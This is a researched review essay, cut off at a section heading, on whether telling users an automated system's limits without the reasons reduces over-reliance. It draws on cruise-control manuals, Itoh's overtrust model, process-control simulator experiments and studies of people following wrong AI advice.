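# Does telling users what an AI system cannot do, without saying why, reduce over-reliance?

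## What is a limit-only disclosure, and what counts as over-reliance?

Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a set speed and slows it to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. Many versions do not brake for a vehicle that is already standing still when it comes into range, such as the last car in a traffic jam. Volvo and Kia disclose this limit in their manuals without explaining the reason for it. Volvo's *Radar sensor*, a manual page for an older system, states that the cruise control does not brake for stationary vehicles. Kia's *Limitations of Smart Cruise Control* lists "Stopped vehicles" among eleven things that the sensor cannot detect.

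In *Toward overtrust-free advanced driver assistance systems*, Itoh traces the gap to the laser radar, which in a conventional system cannot distinguish the reflectors on a guardrail from those on the back of a car. A system that braked for every stationary reflection would brake for guardrails, so engineers make it ignore objects that are not moving.

A carmaker can therefore write the notice in two ways. It can give a limit-only disclosure, which states what a system cannot do without giving a reason, by saying only that the system does not brake for stopped vehicles. Or it can add the sentence about guardrails, which is a causal explanation. The maker of a medical decision aid or a chatbot has the same choice. Makers and regulators often choose the shorter notice. For example, Transport Canada's *Adaptive cruise control*, an advice page for drivers, includes the sentence "The system may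 not respond to stopped vehicles." Makers and regulators hope such notices will reduce over-reliance, which means acting on a system's output, or leaving the system in control, when it is wrong or cannot do the task.

### What a notice can contain

A notice about an automated system can contain five kinds of information. The table gives an example of each for the cruise control; the error rate is invented.

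| Content | Example | Part of a limit-only disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| That errors happen | The system cannot handle every traffic situation. | Implied |
| How often | The system misses 3 in every 100 slower vehicles. | Sometimes |
| Where | The system does not brake for stopped vehicles. | Always |
| Why | The radar cannot tell a stopped car from a guardrail reflector. | Never |
| What harm follows | Relying on the system too much can cause a fatal crash. | Sometimes |

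A notice that gives only the information in the top row is a general warning, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes." A targeted disclosure names the tasks, inputs or situations in which a system fails. A limit-only disclosure is a targeted disclosure that doesn't explain why the system fails.

A warning about harm doesn't explain why a system has a limit, though it is easy to mistake for an explanation. Toyota's *Dynamic radar cruise control* warns that over-reliance may lead to death or serious injury, which gives the driver a reason to respect the limit but doesn't explain why it exists. Volvo's *Switching target vehicles with Adaptive Cruise Control* is more specific but also omits the cause. If the car ahead moves aside at more than about 30 km/h and reveals a stationary vehicle, the system ignores that vehicle and accelerates to the stored speed.

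The line between stating where a system fails and explaining why is not always clear. Volvo's *Adaptive cruise control conditions and limitations*, which covers a system that does brake for some stopped cars, adds that the system can misinterpret stationary vehicles at high speeds, which perhaps partly explains the limit. Notices also differ greatly in length. Kia lists more than forty circumstances that may interfere with the system, from insects on the windshield to wide open spaces, before it mentions stopped vehicles. An experiment on one clear sentence about one limit does not test a list like that.

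A capability limit is the boundary beyond which nobody can count on the system to do its task. A sensor that fails at random on a clear day has malfunctioned rather than reached a limit. The designed limit is the boundary within which the maker guarantees that the system works. The actual limit usually lies further out, because a system may keep working for a while past the designed limit.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

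Much of this field's vocabulary comes from a review, *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004). It defines trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as taking a system's advice or letting a car brake for itself. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Over-reliance is relying on a system more than its abilities justify. Under-reliance is rejecting a system, or switching it off, when it would have been right. Lee and See use the older terms "misuse" and "disuse" for these two behaviours. Calibration is how closely a user's trust or reliance matches the system's performance.

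Later writers keep the distinction between attitude and behaviour. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that over-reliance is a behaviour: a person either adopts a wrong output or hands over a task they should have kept. Trust and reliance do not always occur together. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that a person may also distrust a system but have to use it.

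Lee and See adopt a chain from social psychology in which information shapes beliefs, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Workload, time pressure and self-confidence interfere with this process. A notice provides information at the start of the chain, while over-reliance is behaviour at the end. A driver can read, understand and believe the sentence about stopped cars and still brake too late. So a questionnaire in which people report less trust after reading a notice does not establish that they rely on the system less.

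Lee and See also divide the information that trust is based on into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliably and in which situations. Process is how it works, including its algorithms and, in a car, its sensors. Purpose is what the designers built it for. A limit is performance information and its cause is process information, so a limit-only disclosure gives users the first without the second.

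Using a formal model of trust, Itoh classifies the stopped-car example under purpose instead, reasoning that a driver who expects the system to brake for a stopped car has misunderstood what the function is for. The disagreement changes little about how to word a notice, since "does not brake for stopped cars" contains no process information under either classification.

Telling users the reason for a limit could lower their reliance on a system or raise it. Lee and See observe that a user who understands the process can estimate performance from it. For example, a driver who knows about the guardrail reflectors can work out that the system probably won't respond to a stalled truck or a fallen ladder either, while a driver who knows only about stopped cars has to guess. But Lee and See also expect people to trust automation more when they can understand its algorithms and the algorithms seem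 capable of the task.

### How researchers measure over-reliance

For systems that give advice, researchers measure over-reliance by counting how often people accept wrong advice. A stricter measure records the person's own answer first. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when someone starts with the right answer, receives wrong advice and switches to it. Someone who starts with a wrong answer and then accepts wrong advice would count under the looser measure but not this one. Raees and Papangelis, who reviewed 22 studies, exclude work that reports only agreement with the system, because agreement alone cannot show whether the advice changed anyone's mind or whether following it was right.

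For systems that act, the usual measure is late take-over. Some studies time the driver's response to a take-over request, which is an automated car's call to the driver to resume control. Itoh put twelve drivers in a simulator that issued no such call, and recorded when they braked of their own accord. Where the car ahead was slowing down, the speed at that moment gave an estimate of how willing the driver was to rely on the system:

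willingness = 1 − (speed at braking in km/h ÷ 100)

A driver who braked at once at 100 km/h scored 0, and a driver who let the system slow the car to 5 km/h scored 0.95. A high score was reasonable when the car ahead slowed gently, because the system could cope. When the car ahead braked at 0.35 g, beyond the system's maximum of 0.25 g, waiting was over-reliance. The drivers crashed three times in 84 runs of that scenario, and once in 36 runs in which the car ahead changed lanes and revealed a stopped queue. Itoh had told them that the system's braking had a limit, but not its value, and had told them nothing about stopped objects. The crashes show that over-reliance happens, but without a better-informed group for comparison, they don't show how a notice would affect it.

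A third measure is failure to check, as when drivers take their eyes off the road or their hands off the wheel, or users don't open a cited source. *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), used such evidence to examine a crash in Culver City, California. A Tesla on Autopilot was following another vehicle, which changed lanes to get round a parked fire truck. The Tesla then accelerated and hit the truck at about 31 mph. During 29 minutes of Autopilot use on that trip, the car had detected hands on the wheel for 78 seconds, though the NTSB had concluded after an earlier crash that this is a weak sign of attention. Its statement of probable cause included the driver's "inattention and overreliance" and an Autopilot design that let him disengage from driving. Tesla's manual contained a limit-only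 disclosure of almost exactly this situation, but the driver had never read it. The crash is therefore evidence that notices go unread, but it doesn't show whether their wording works when people do read them.

All of these measures catch one kind of error, and a notice could improve every one of them simply by putting people off the system. Suppose a system gives 100 pieces of advice, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. These figures are invented:

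| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | All advice followed (of 100) | Good decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 72 | 16 | 88 | 76 |
| Notice A | 56 | 12 | 68 | 64 |
| Notice B | 72 | 6 | 78 | 86 |

A good decision here means following right advice or rejecting wrong advice. Notice A cuts over-reliance by a quarter, from 16 cases to 12, and would look like a success in a study that measured only responses to wrong advice. But its readers also reject 24 pieces of right advice instead of 8. Without a notice, people followed 90% of right advice and 80% of wrong advice; with Notice A they follow 70% and 60%. The gap is still ten points, so they are warier but no better at telling good advice from bad. Their overall reliance was 8 points above the system's 80% accuracy and is now 12 points below it, which is a worse match. Notice B lowers reliance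 where it should be lower. Lee and See call this specificity, meaning that trust varies with the particular function or moment instead of staying at one level for the whole system.

### How readily people follow wrong advice

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measures over-reliance in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer. The researchers picked questions that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult the model. In the conditions with no money at stake, the pooled share of correct answers was 27.5% without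 AI and 9.2% with it. In the one experiment that recorded confidence, the mean on a 100-point scale was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. Small payments for right answers and penalties for wrong ones made people consult the model less and answer more accurately, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI.

This is close to a worst case, since the advice was nearly always wrong. The design has no equivalent of the "right advice" column in the table above, so it cannot show whether people would have followed good advice more readily than bad. When AI advice is mostly right, under-reliance can be more common than over-reliance. The question-answering teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) gave up a correct answer for wrong AI advice in only 1.7% of cases and passed up 3.9% of their chances to gain from correct advice. However, over-reliance rose above 10% when several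 AI systems agreed on a wrong answer.

### The comparison the question needs

Marcoccia and colleagues varied access to AI and the money at stake, but not what people knew about the model's limits. They leave open whether teaching users how and when language models fail would lead them to say "I don't know" again.

To test a limit-only disclosure, an experimenter needs three groups using the same system: one with no disclosure, one told only the limit, and one told the limit and the reason for it. Comparing the first two groups measures the effect of the limit-only disclosure, and comparing the last two measures the effect of leaving out the reason. A study with only two groups can't measure both effects. If it finds that a full explanation works much better than no disclosure, the limit alone might have worked just as well. If it compares only the two kinds of disclosure, it can't show whether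 either is better than none.

Few studies have all three arms. Itoh and two colleagues studied the role of reasons as early as 2003, using a micro-world, a simplified computer simulation of a plant or other system that participants operate. Much of the other evidence addresses only one of the two differences. However many groups a study has, its participants must also face situations both within and beyond the limit, because otherwise Notice A and Notice B look like the same kind of success.

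## Why would a user go past a limit they have been told about?

A driver who has read that the cruise control does not brake for stopped cars may still leave it on while approaching a stationary queue. The driver may have forgotten the warning, may no longer believe it because nothing has gone wrong so far, or may be taking the risk knowingly. Inagaki and Itoh (2013) separate these cases by treating overtrust as a misjudgement of the situation and over-reliance as a choice of action, which also depends on the benefits the driver expects and the time left to step in. A notice can correct a misjudgement, but it probably has less effect on a driver who understands the situation and thinks the saved effort is worth the risk.

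### Itoh's model of overtrust

Itoh defines overtrust by comparing what a system can do with what its user expects. To find the system's trustworthiness, take every situation that the designers built it to handle, multiply the chance of success in each by how often that situation occurs, and add up the results:

trustworthiness = sum of (chance of success in a situation × chance that the situation occurs)

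In Itoh's example, a cruise control can brake at up to 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. It always works when gentle or moderate braking is enough, but it fails one time in ten when the car needs its hardest braking.

| Braking needed | How often | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 g | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 to 0.15 g | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 0.15 to 0.25 g | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
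| Total | 1.0 | | 0.98 |

The sum excludes emergencies that need more than 0.25 g. The designers never meant the system to handle them, so its failures there do not lower its trustworthiness.

Trust is the same sum, but taken over the situations the user thinks the system can handle, using the user's own guesses at the probabilities. Itoh imagines a driver who has experienced braking of up to 0.2 g, takes that to be roughly the maximum, and has never seen the system fail. The driver thinks 0.1 g is enough 60% of the time and up to 0.2 g is needed the other 40%. The driver's trust is then 1 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4 = 1.0.

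That is higher than 0.98, but Itoh does not count it as overtrust, because the system sometimes fails when it has to brake at 0.25 g and this driver never expects it to brake that hard. (The example works only if all the failures occur above 0.2 g. If some occurred at 0.18 g, the driver would be slightly overconfident.) Another driver might expect the system to succeed 90% of the time in every situation, including a stopped queue. That driver's total of 0.9 is below the system's 0.98, but the expectation about the queue is far too high. Comparing the two totals therefore cannot show whether a driver overtrusts the system.

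Itoh instead calls trust excessive if any of these conditions holds:

- The user expects too high a success rate in a situation that the system was built for.
- The user expects the system to work in a wider range of situations than its designers intended, such as braking harder than 0.25 g.
- The user is mistaken about what the function is, for example by expecting cruise control to stop for a parked car.

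Telling users only what a system's limits are can correct mistaken beliefs about its range or function. It does little to correct an overestimate of how often the system succeeds within those limits. For that problem, Itoh thinks the main task is to make the system more reliable.

None of the three conditions concerns how the system works. Inagaki (2016), in *Human-Machine Collaborations for Sensible Automated Driving*, addresses this gap with a hypothetical driver who does not know how a lane-following system works and assumes that not knowing is fine. Then another vehicle cuts in, the system loses the lane markings, and its steering becomes unstable. A driver who has only a list of limits is in much the same position when something happens that is not on the list.

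### The ripple effect

Users also revise their expectations with experience. Itoh's "ripple effect" is the tendency for success in easy situations to raise a user's expectations for harder, untried ones. After a system handles dozens of gentle slowdowns, a driver becomes more confident that it will handle both the next one and an emergency stop.

Itoh compares this to a supervisor who sees a subordinate do an easy task well and then expects them to manage a harder one. That expectation is often sensible with people, whose skills grow with practice, but a cruise control that brakes at 0.25 g will not brake harder with use. Itoh reports signs of the effect in the 2003 micro-world experiment and in the driving simulator, but adds that the model still lacks quantitative verification.

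People also extrapolate from a chatbot's successes. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of people seeing a language model get something right or wrong and then judging where else it would succeed. The judgements were consistent enough for software to predict them. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them, because the models' abilities did not follow the pattern people expected.

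In principle, stating a limit should keep users from extending their trust past it. A driver who knows that the system cannot brake harder than 0.25 g has no reason to treat fifty gentle stops as evidence that it can make a hard one. But a user who goes slightly past the designed limit will often find that the system still works, and will learn that the stated limit was cautious.

Many users suspect from the start that stated limits are conservative. Occupational Health & Safety's *Why Warnings Fail* (2004) says that people often assume a product has a very large safety margin, and that they learn from experience that warnings are frequent and accidents few. Similarly, the Arizona Department of Transportation's *What effect do posted speed limits have on actual traffic speeds?* advises that unrealistically low speed limits invite violation "even by responsible drivers". Neither page reports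 an experiment, and a speed limit restricts the driver, not the machine. Still, if a carmaker states every limit conservatively, its customers have many chances to find that the manual is wrong.

### How quickly success undermines a stated limit

A calculation with invented numbers shows how fast successes past a stated limit could convince a user that the limit is too cautious. Suppose the user has read about the limit and considers two possibilities: past it, the system succeeds only 10% of the time, or it still succeeds 90% of the time. A success is nine times as likely in the second case, so by Bayes' rule each success divides the odds of the first case by nine.

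One user starts out undecided and thinks there is a 50% chance that the cliff exists. Another has heard a convincing reason for the limit and puts the chance at 99%.

| Successes beyond the limit | Undecided user: belief in a cliff | Undecided user: expected success next time | Convinced user: belief in a cliff | Convinced user: expected success next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 99% | 11% |
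| 1 | 10% | 82% | 92% | 17% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 89% | 55% | 46% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 90% | 12% | 80% |

The reason makes a large difference before the first attempt, when the convinced user expects to fail about nine times in ten and will probably stay inside the limit. After three successes, the two users expect nearly the same thing. On these numbers, a reason is much better at preventing a first attempt than at preventing more attempts after repeated success. This matters for cruise control because the system stays on unless the driver acts, so a driver can first go past the limit through inattention, without deciding to test it.

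If the system's performance dropped sharply at the stated limit, three successes in a row past it would happen only once in a thousand tries, so both users are right to conclude that the system still works somewhat beyond the limit. The danger is that they still don't know how far beyond.

The calculation may also underestimate the effect of giving a reason, because it includes only the effect on the user's starting belief and not on how the user interprets later successes. Suppose a lane-keeping system carries the notice "do not use in fog." Without a reason, every uneventful trip in fog counts as evidence against the notice. A driver who knows that the camera cannot see lane markings through fog can attribute the same trip to thin fog and still believe in the limit.

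Real people do not follow Bayes' rule closely either. Under the rule, a warning should have the same final effect whether it comes before or after a run of safe experience. Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, tested this by asking people to choose 100 times between two buttons. One always paid 10 cents, while the other paid 13 cents but had a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $15. Some participants read about that risk at the start and others after 50 choices. During the last 50 choices, when everyone had the same information, those warned late picked the risky button 19% more often. With 58 people in the analysis, the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold, though Barron and colleagues found the effect across several variations. The risky button also paid slightly more on average, so choosing it was not necessarily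 a mistake.

Barron and colleagues also cite an earlier study of cisapride, a stomach drug that received a strong warning label in the US in 1995. Smalley and colleagues (2000) found that after the warning, use fell 17% among first-time users but rose 2% among repeat users. Barron and colleagues acknowledge that such groups can differ in other ways.

Other experiments conflict with this. In *What influences the impact of warning labels in decisions from description-plus-experience*, Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and colleagues expected prior experience to weaken a warning's effect, but found that the amount of experience made no difference. The labels also increased risk taking. *Warning* (2026), a paper in the *Journal of Behavioral Decision Making*, offers a possible explanation. A warning can draw attention to an action that people would not otherwise have considered, and if the action usually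 turns out well, they do it more often as they gain experience. Telling users about a limit that few would have approached might therefore prompt some to test it. The case for warning people before they first use a system is plausible, but the evidence is mixed.

### Three ways a reason could help

Giving a reason might make a limit more credible. A driver could assume that "does not brake for stopped vehicles" was written out of legal caution. A driver who also knows about the guardrail reflectors understands that engineers made the system ignore stationary objects on purpose, so it won't turn out to do more than the notice says. A reason might also help users remember the limit and work out cases that the notice doesn't list.

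Research on product warnings seems the natural place to look for evidence. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) recommends four components: a signal word such as "DANGER", a description of the hazard, the consequences, and instructions for avoiding it. It suggests that the description might explain the mechanism so that people understand the hazard, but cautions that few people will read a long description.

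The studies they cite on explicit wording, however, are about describing consequences. "Severe lung injury can result" works better than "you could be injured" on measures that include perceived danger, intended caution and the use of protective equipment. *Effects of Explicitness in Conveying Severity Information in Product Warnings* found that people who read explicit warnings on common consumer products rated the possible injuries as more severe and reported a stronger intention to be careful, but it did not measure behaviour. More importantly, a statement of harm is not a causal explanation. These results support adding "you could hit the car at full speed" to a notice, but they don't show whether the sentence about guardrails would help.

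When researchers measured behaviour, people were more likely to follow specific instructions, even without a reason. The University Record's *Product warning labels* describes an experiment in which replacing "use in a well-ventilated area" with "open a window" more than doubled the number of people who complied.

Smith (2010), in *On-product Warnings as Reminders*, watched 187 students install a memory chip in a computer. They had first seen the manual for 15 seconds or five minutes, then spent ten minutes on an unrelated task. However long they had spent with the manual, students complied more when a label on the machine listed the steps, such as unplugging the power cord and wearing a wrist strap against static, than when it stated that incorrect installation could damage the computer. The more effective label gave instructions and hardly any explanation, apart from a symbol for static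 discharge.

In Smith's experiment, both the label and a longer look at the manual improved compliance, so a reminder at the point of use helped even people who had had time to read the instructions. Drivers probably remember their car manuals less well. Smith cites a survey of 365 people in which only 59% reported reading the manual for the car they drove most, and those readers had covered about half of it. Giving a reason for a limit can't help people remember a page they haven't read, and Smith's experiment doesn't show whether it would help those who have, because the labels didn't vary the explanation.

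The idea that reasons help users infer unlisted cases has even less direct support. *Cybersecurity Warnings as Safety-Relevant Learning Mechanisms* (Chiantera, Arciulo and Di Nocera, 2026) reviewed 17 studies of warnings about threats such as phishing emails. None tested whether people applied what they had learned to new situations or retained it over time. The review also cites phishing experiments in which describing a system's reliability was not always enough to guide behaviour, while experience and feedback had a more direct effect. That fits the calculation above, in which a few successes outweigh a strong initial belief.

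### Does any reason work?

One experiment seems to suggest that even an empty reason changes behaviour. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), an experimenter approached 120 people at a university copying machine and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, or "because I'm in a rush". The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

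| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour: agreed | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour: agreed | 24% | 24% | 42% |

Popular accounts usually mention only the top row. Each percentage comes from 15 to 25 people. Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, combined the two rows and found that 37.5% agreed when given no reason and 50% when given an empty one. The 12.5-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

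In *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, Folkes (1985) ran four further studies and did not reproduce the original result. The content of the reason mattered, because people were less willing to help someone who did not want to wait than someone who felt really sick. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, a much weaker claim than the one their experiment is usually cited for.

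Staying within a system's limits takes continuing effort, so it resembles the large favour more than the small one. For the large favour, the empty reason did not increase compliance, and even the advantage of the real reason was not statistically significant. When a carmaker adds "due to sensor limitations" to a notice, the phrase is close to "because I have to make copies", so this research gives little cause to expect it to help. If reasons work, it is probably because people learn something about the system from them.

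### The false sense of mastery

Knowing the reason for a limit could also make people less careful. A driver who knows only that lane keeping does not work in fog has a simple rule to follow, but one who also knows that the camera cannot see lane markings in fog may feel able to judge when the rule applies. If the markings look clear enough through the windshield, that driver may leave the system on, although the camera may see less than a person does.

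The guardrail explanation is true, but it can lead to a similar mistake. A driver might conclude that the system will brake for a stopped car on a road without guardrails. It won't, because the engineers made it ignore stationary objects everywhere.

On this rival view, giving users a reason makes them think they understand the system better than they do, and so they rely on it more, as some experiments with explanations have found. Users who know the cause of a limit can apply it to situations the notice doesn't list. This can lead them to avoid a stalled truck, but it can also lead them to trust the system on a road without guardrails. An experiment that tests only the situation named in the notice would miss both effects.

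## What happened in micro-world experiments when the reason was withheld?

Itoh, Inahashi and Tanaka (2003) ran an early test of whether reasons matter, using a simulated industrial process. They gave three groups of participants different amounts of information about the limits of an automated system. They reported the work in *自動化システムの限界とその根拠の情報不足による過信* (roughly, "Overtrust due to a lack of information about an automated system's limits and the reasons for them") and presented it in English the same year as *Informing Limit of Ability and its Reasons for Reducing Overtrust in Automation*. Itoh later called it a very simple experiment.

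The researchers treated trust as the range of conditions in which a participant expected the automation to succeed. They compared that range with the designed limit, which the makers guarantee, and the actual limit, which is wider. Every group learned the designed limit. The second group also learned the actual limit, and the third learned both limits and the reasons for them.

According to the abstract, the results suggest that telling users both the limits and the reason for them is an effective way to prevent overtrust. The abstract contains no results for the separate groups. The group results in the table are second-hand, from a summary of the paper on a Japanese research blog.

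| What participants knew | How far they expected the automation to work |
|---|---|
| Designed limit | Expectations sometimes widened with experience |
| Designed and actual limits | Expectations tended to reach the actual limit from the start |
| Both limits and the reasons | Expectations tended to stay short of the actual limit and widened less |

Suppose a tank controller usually works for inflows of up to 80 litres a minute, but its maker guarantees it only up to 60 (both numbers are invented). A participant who knows only the guaranteed limit might at first expect the controller to work up to 60, then raise that to 70 after a run of good results. Someone who knows both limits might expect it to work up to 80 from the first trial. Someone who also knows the reasons for the limits might settle on 65 and stay there.

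The blogger's explanation is that people in the first group were trying to find out where the automation really stopped working. People in the second group already knew, and apparently reasoned that nothing would go wrong before that point. If so, a maker who discloses the actual limit without a reason loses the safety margin at once, while one who discloses only the designed limit may lose it gradually.

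Whether the second group overtrusted the system depends on the definition of overtrust. The 2003 abstract seems to use the word only for expectations that exceed the system's actual limit, so a participant who expects success at 80 litres, just inside that limit, does not overtrust the controller. Under Itoh's later model, the same participant does, because the model counts any expectation beyond what the designers intended.

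Using the margin isn't always a mistake, either. Say the controller succeeds nine times in ten at 70 litres, and each success saves the operator effort worth one point. If a failure loses the operator 5 points, relying on the controller gains 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 points on average. If a failure loses 50 points, relying on it loses 4.1 points on average. The third group's caution suits a system whose failures are serious, such as a car, but could be under-reliance where failures are minor.

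### What the three groups leave open

In *情報と経験に基づく過信への過程とその多様性の認知工学的解析*, a summary of the grant project that included this experiment, Itoh concludes that people come to overtrust automation more easily when they lack information about its limits and the reasons for them. The experiment supports the part about reasons better than the part about limits. All three groups knew at least the designed limit, so the experiment can't show how much better, if at all, it is to disclose only the limit than to say nothing.

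The experiment also had no group that was told the designed limit and the reason for it, but not the actual limit. A carmaker would give drivers this information by adding one sentence of explanation to an ordinary manual. The cleanest comparison is between the second and third groups, which differed only in whether they were given reasons. But both groups knew how large the safety margin was, and a driver reading a manual usually doesn't. A reason might help that driver more, because without one the driver would be tempted to look for the real limit. It might also help less, if the third group benefited partly from understanding why the two limits differed.

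It is not entirely clear what the "reasons" contained. The abstract mentions only the reason for the limits, but the blog summary ends by recommending that designers explain both why the limits exist and what happens when someone exceeds them. If the third group also read about the consequences, its caution may have come from a warning about harm, which is known to make people more careful on its own. Separating the effect of the reason from that of the warning would require another group that learned the limits and the consequences but not the reason. A further group could read an equally long text with no explanation, to check whether the third group was more cautious simply because it had spent more time thinking about limits.

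The abstract reports participants' expectations, which may differ from how they acted. Neither the abstract nor the project summary gives the number of participants or the size of the differences, so the experiment gives reason to expect explanations to help but doesn't show how much. A 2026 driving study has since made a similar comparison.

### Overtrust that began with a slip

Itoh later used a micro-world to study how people come to expect a system to succeed beyond its limit. *Necessity of Supporting Situation Awareness for Preventing Overtrust in Automation* (2008, also published in a journal in 2010) reports that 3 of 33 participants came to trust the automation too much after using it by accident. They had meant to control the process by hand but pressed the button for automatic control. The operation happened to succeed, and they then expected more of the automation than it could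 deliver. Itoh, Inahashi and Tanaka had suggested in 2004 that unintended use could have this effect.

Three people out of 33 is 9%, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 24%. A more useful figure would be how many of the people who pressed the wrong button and succeeded went on to overtrust the system. That share would be 100% if only three people made the slip, but 20% if fifteen did. The abstract doesn't report how many made it.

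The result still matters for notices because these participants never decided to test the limit, so knowing the reason for it would not have stopped them. Itoh proposes helping operators keep track of the situation, presumably including whether the automation is on. That addresses the slip itself, which no wording in a manual would do.

### Being warned and seeing the system fail

A laboratory in Berlin tested another alternative to giving notice without a reason, which was to let people see the automation fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, recruited 24 engineering students and later excluded one for not following the procedure. The students ran the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft, in which automatic subsystems controlled oxygen, pressure and other cabin conditions. Occasionally a valve leaked or a sensor broke, and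 a decision aid raised an alarm, named the fault and listed the repair steps.

The students could check the aid's work by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. The software logged every click. At the same time, the students had two side tasks, recording a reading once a minute and clicking on a symbol that appeared at unpredictable times.

On the first day, all the students spent four hours learning to find and manage faults by hand. On the second day they trained with the aid, and the researchers told them all that it could fail and to cross-check the system. The aid then handled all ten training faults correctly for half the students and missed two of the ten for the other half. The researchers gave feedback to make sure that the students noticed the misses.

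The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled 11 correctly, raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Warning only | Warning and two missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute while the aid showed no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Missed the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
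| Relevant readings checked after a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The last two rows give the average for all students, because the groups hardly differed. The top row covers the checks students made in the two minutes before each of the first nine faults.

These students had received a general warning and been told to check, but most of those with no other preparation still missed the first fault that the aid failed to announce. The groups were small (80% probably means 8 people out of 10), but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. After the aid had failed during the test, the students who had received only the warning did nearly as well as the others.

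Students who had seen missed alarms were no less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. Those who caught the error had checked 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed the diagnosis. But about a fifth of those who followed it had first opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong.

Manzey, Bahner and Hüper had earlier run the opposite version, in which the failures in training were wrong diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues report that participants who saw those failures checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than participants who had only heard that failures were possible, but did no more checking when the aid was silent. Bahner and colleagues view this result positively because it suggests that people can trust one function of a device and doubt another. The drawback is that training has to include a failure of every function that matters.

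This contrasts with the ripple effect, but that effect concerns easier and harder versions of one function, whereas the Berlin experiments involved two functions, alarms and diagnoses. In Itoh's driving simulator, the effect of a failure spread between braking situations. After a crash or near miss when the car ahead braked hard, drivers braked earlier the next time it slowed more gently. The three who had crashed when the car ahead braked hard also tended to brake early for a stopped queue. Itoh suggests the crash had made them more attentive, which isn't the same as understanding that the system ignores stationary cars.

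### A larger test

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested 88 engineering students on a newer version of the spacecraft simulation. They told everyone that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them always to check a diagnosis before confirming it. The aid gave half the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave everyone either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one, with 22 students in each of the four groups.

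| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it: no earlier failure | Followed it: one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

The difference in the bottom row is statistically significant, which supports the idea that one experience of failure adds something to a warning. Almost all of it comes from the students who saw only five correct diagnoses. Among those who saw twenty, the gap was three people against two. Reichenbach and colleagues found no significant effect of the number of correct diagnoses, and these counts are too small to show whether the benefit lasted or faded, which matters for a product that people use for years.

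More encouragingly, students in the longer sessions who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the relevant readings, against 92.0% for the others, and the difference persisted through all four half-hour blocks. They did not take significantly longer to decide. Their trust in the aid dropped sharply after the failure and recovered slowly, but did not reach the level of students who had seen only correct diagnoses.

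Neither Berlin paper describes telling students why the aid had failed, so people can become more careful without an explanation. This doesn't contradict the 2003 result, because someone who has seen a failure doesn't need a reason to believe that failures happen, while someone who has only read about a limit may doubt it. An explanation might partly make up for missing experience, though none of these experiments compared the two.

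The Berlin experiments also cannot show how much the warnings achieved, because every participant received one. Differences between the studies suggest that other features of the task matter a great deal. About 74% of the students in the 2008 experiment followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 20% of those in the 2010 experiment who had no earlier failure, although both groups had heard similar warnings. The 2010 students had to pass a test of manual fault-finding to take part, which may explain some of the gap.

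Of the eleven students who followed the final wrong diagnosis in the 2010 experiment, six hadn't checked everything they needed to. The other five had, but four of them apparently hadn't taken in what they saw. An instruction to check can make someone click on the right graph without making them notice what it shows.

### From a simulated plant to a product

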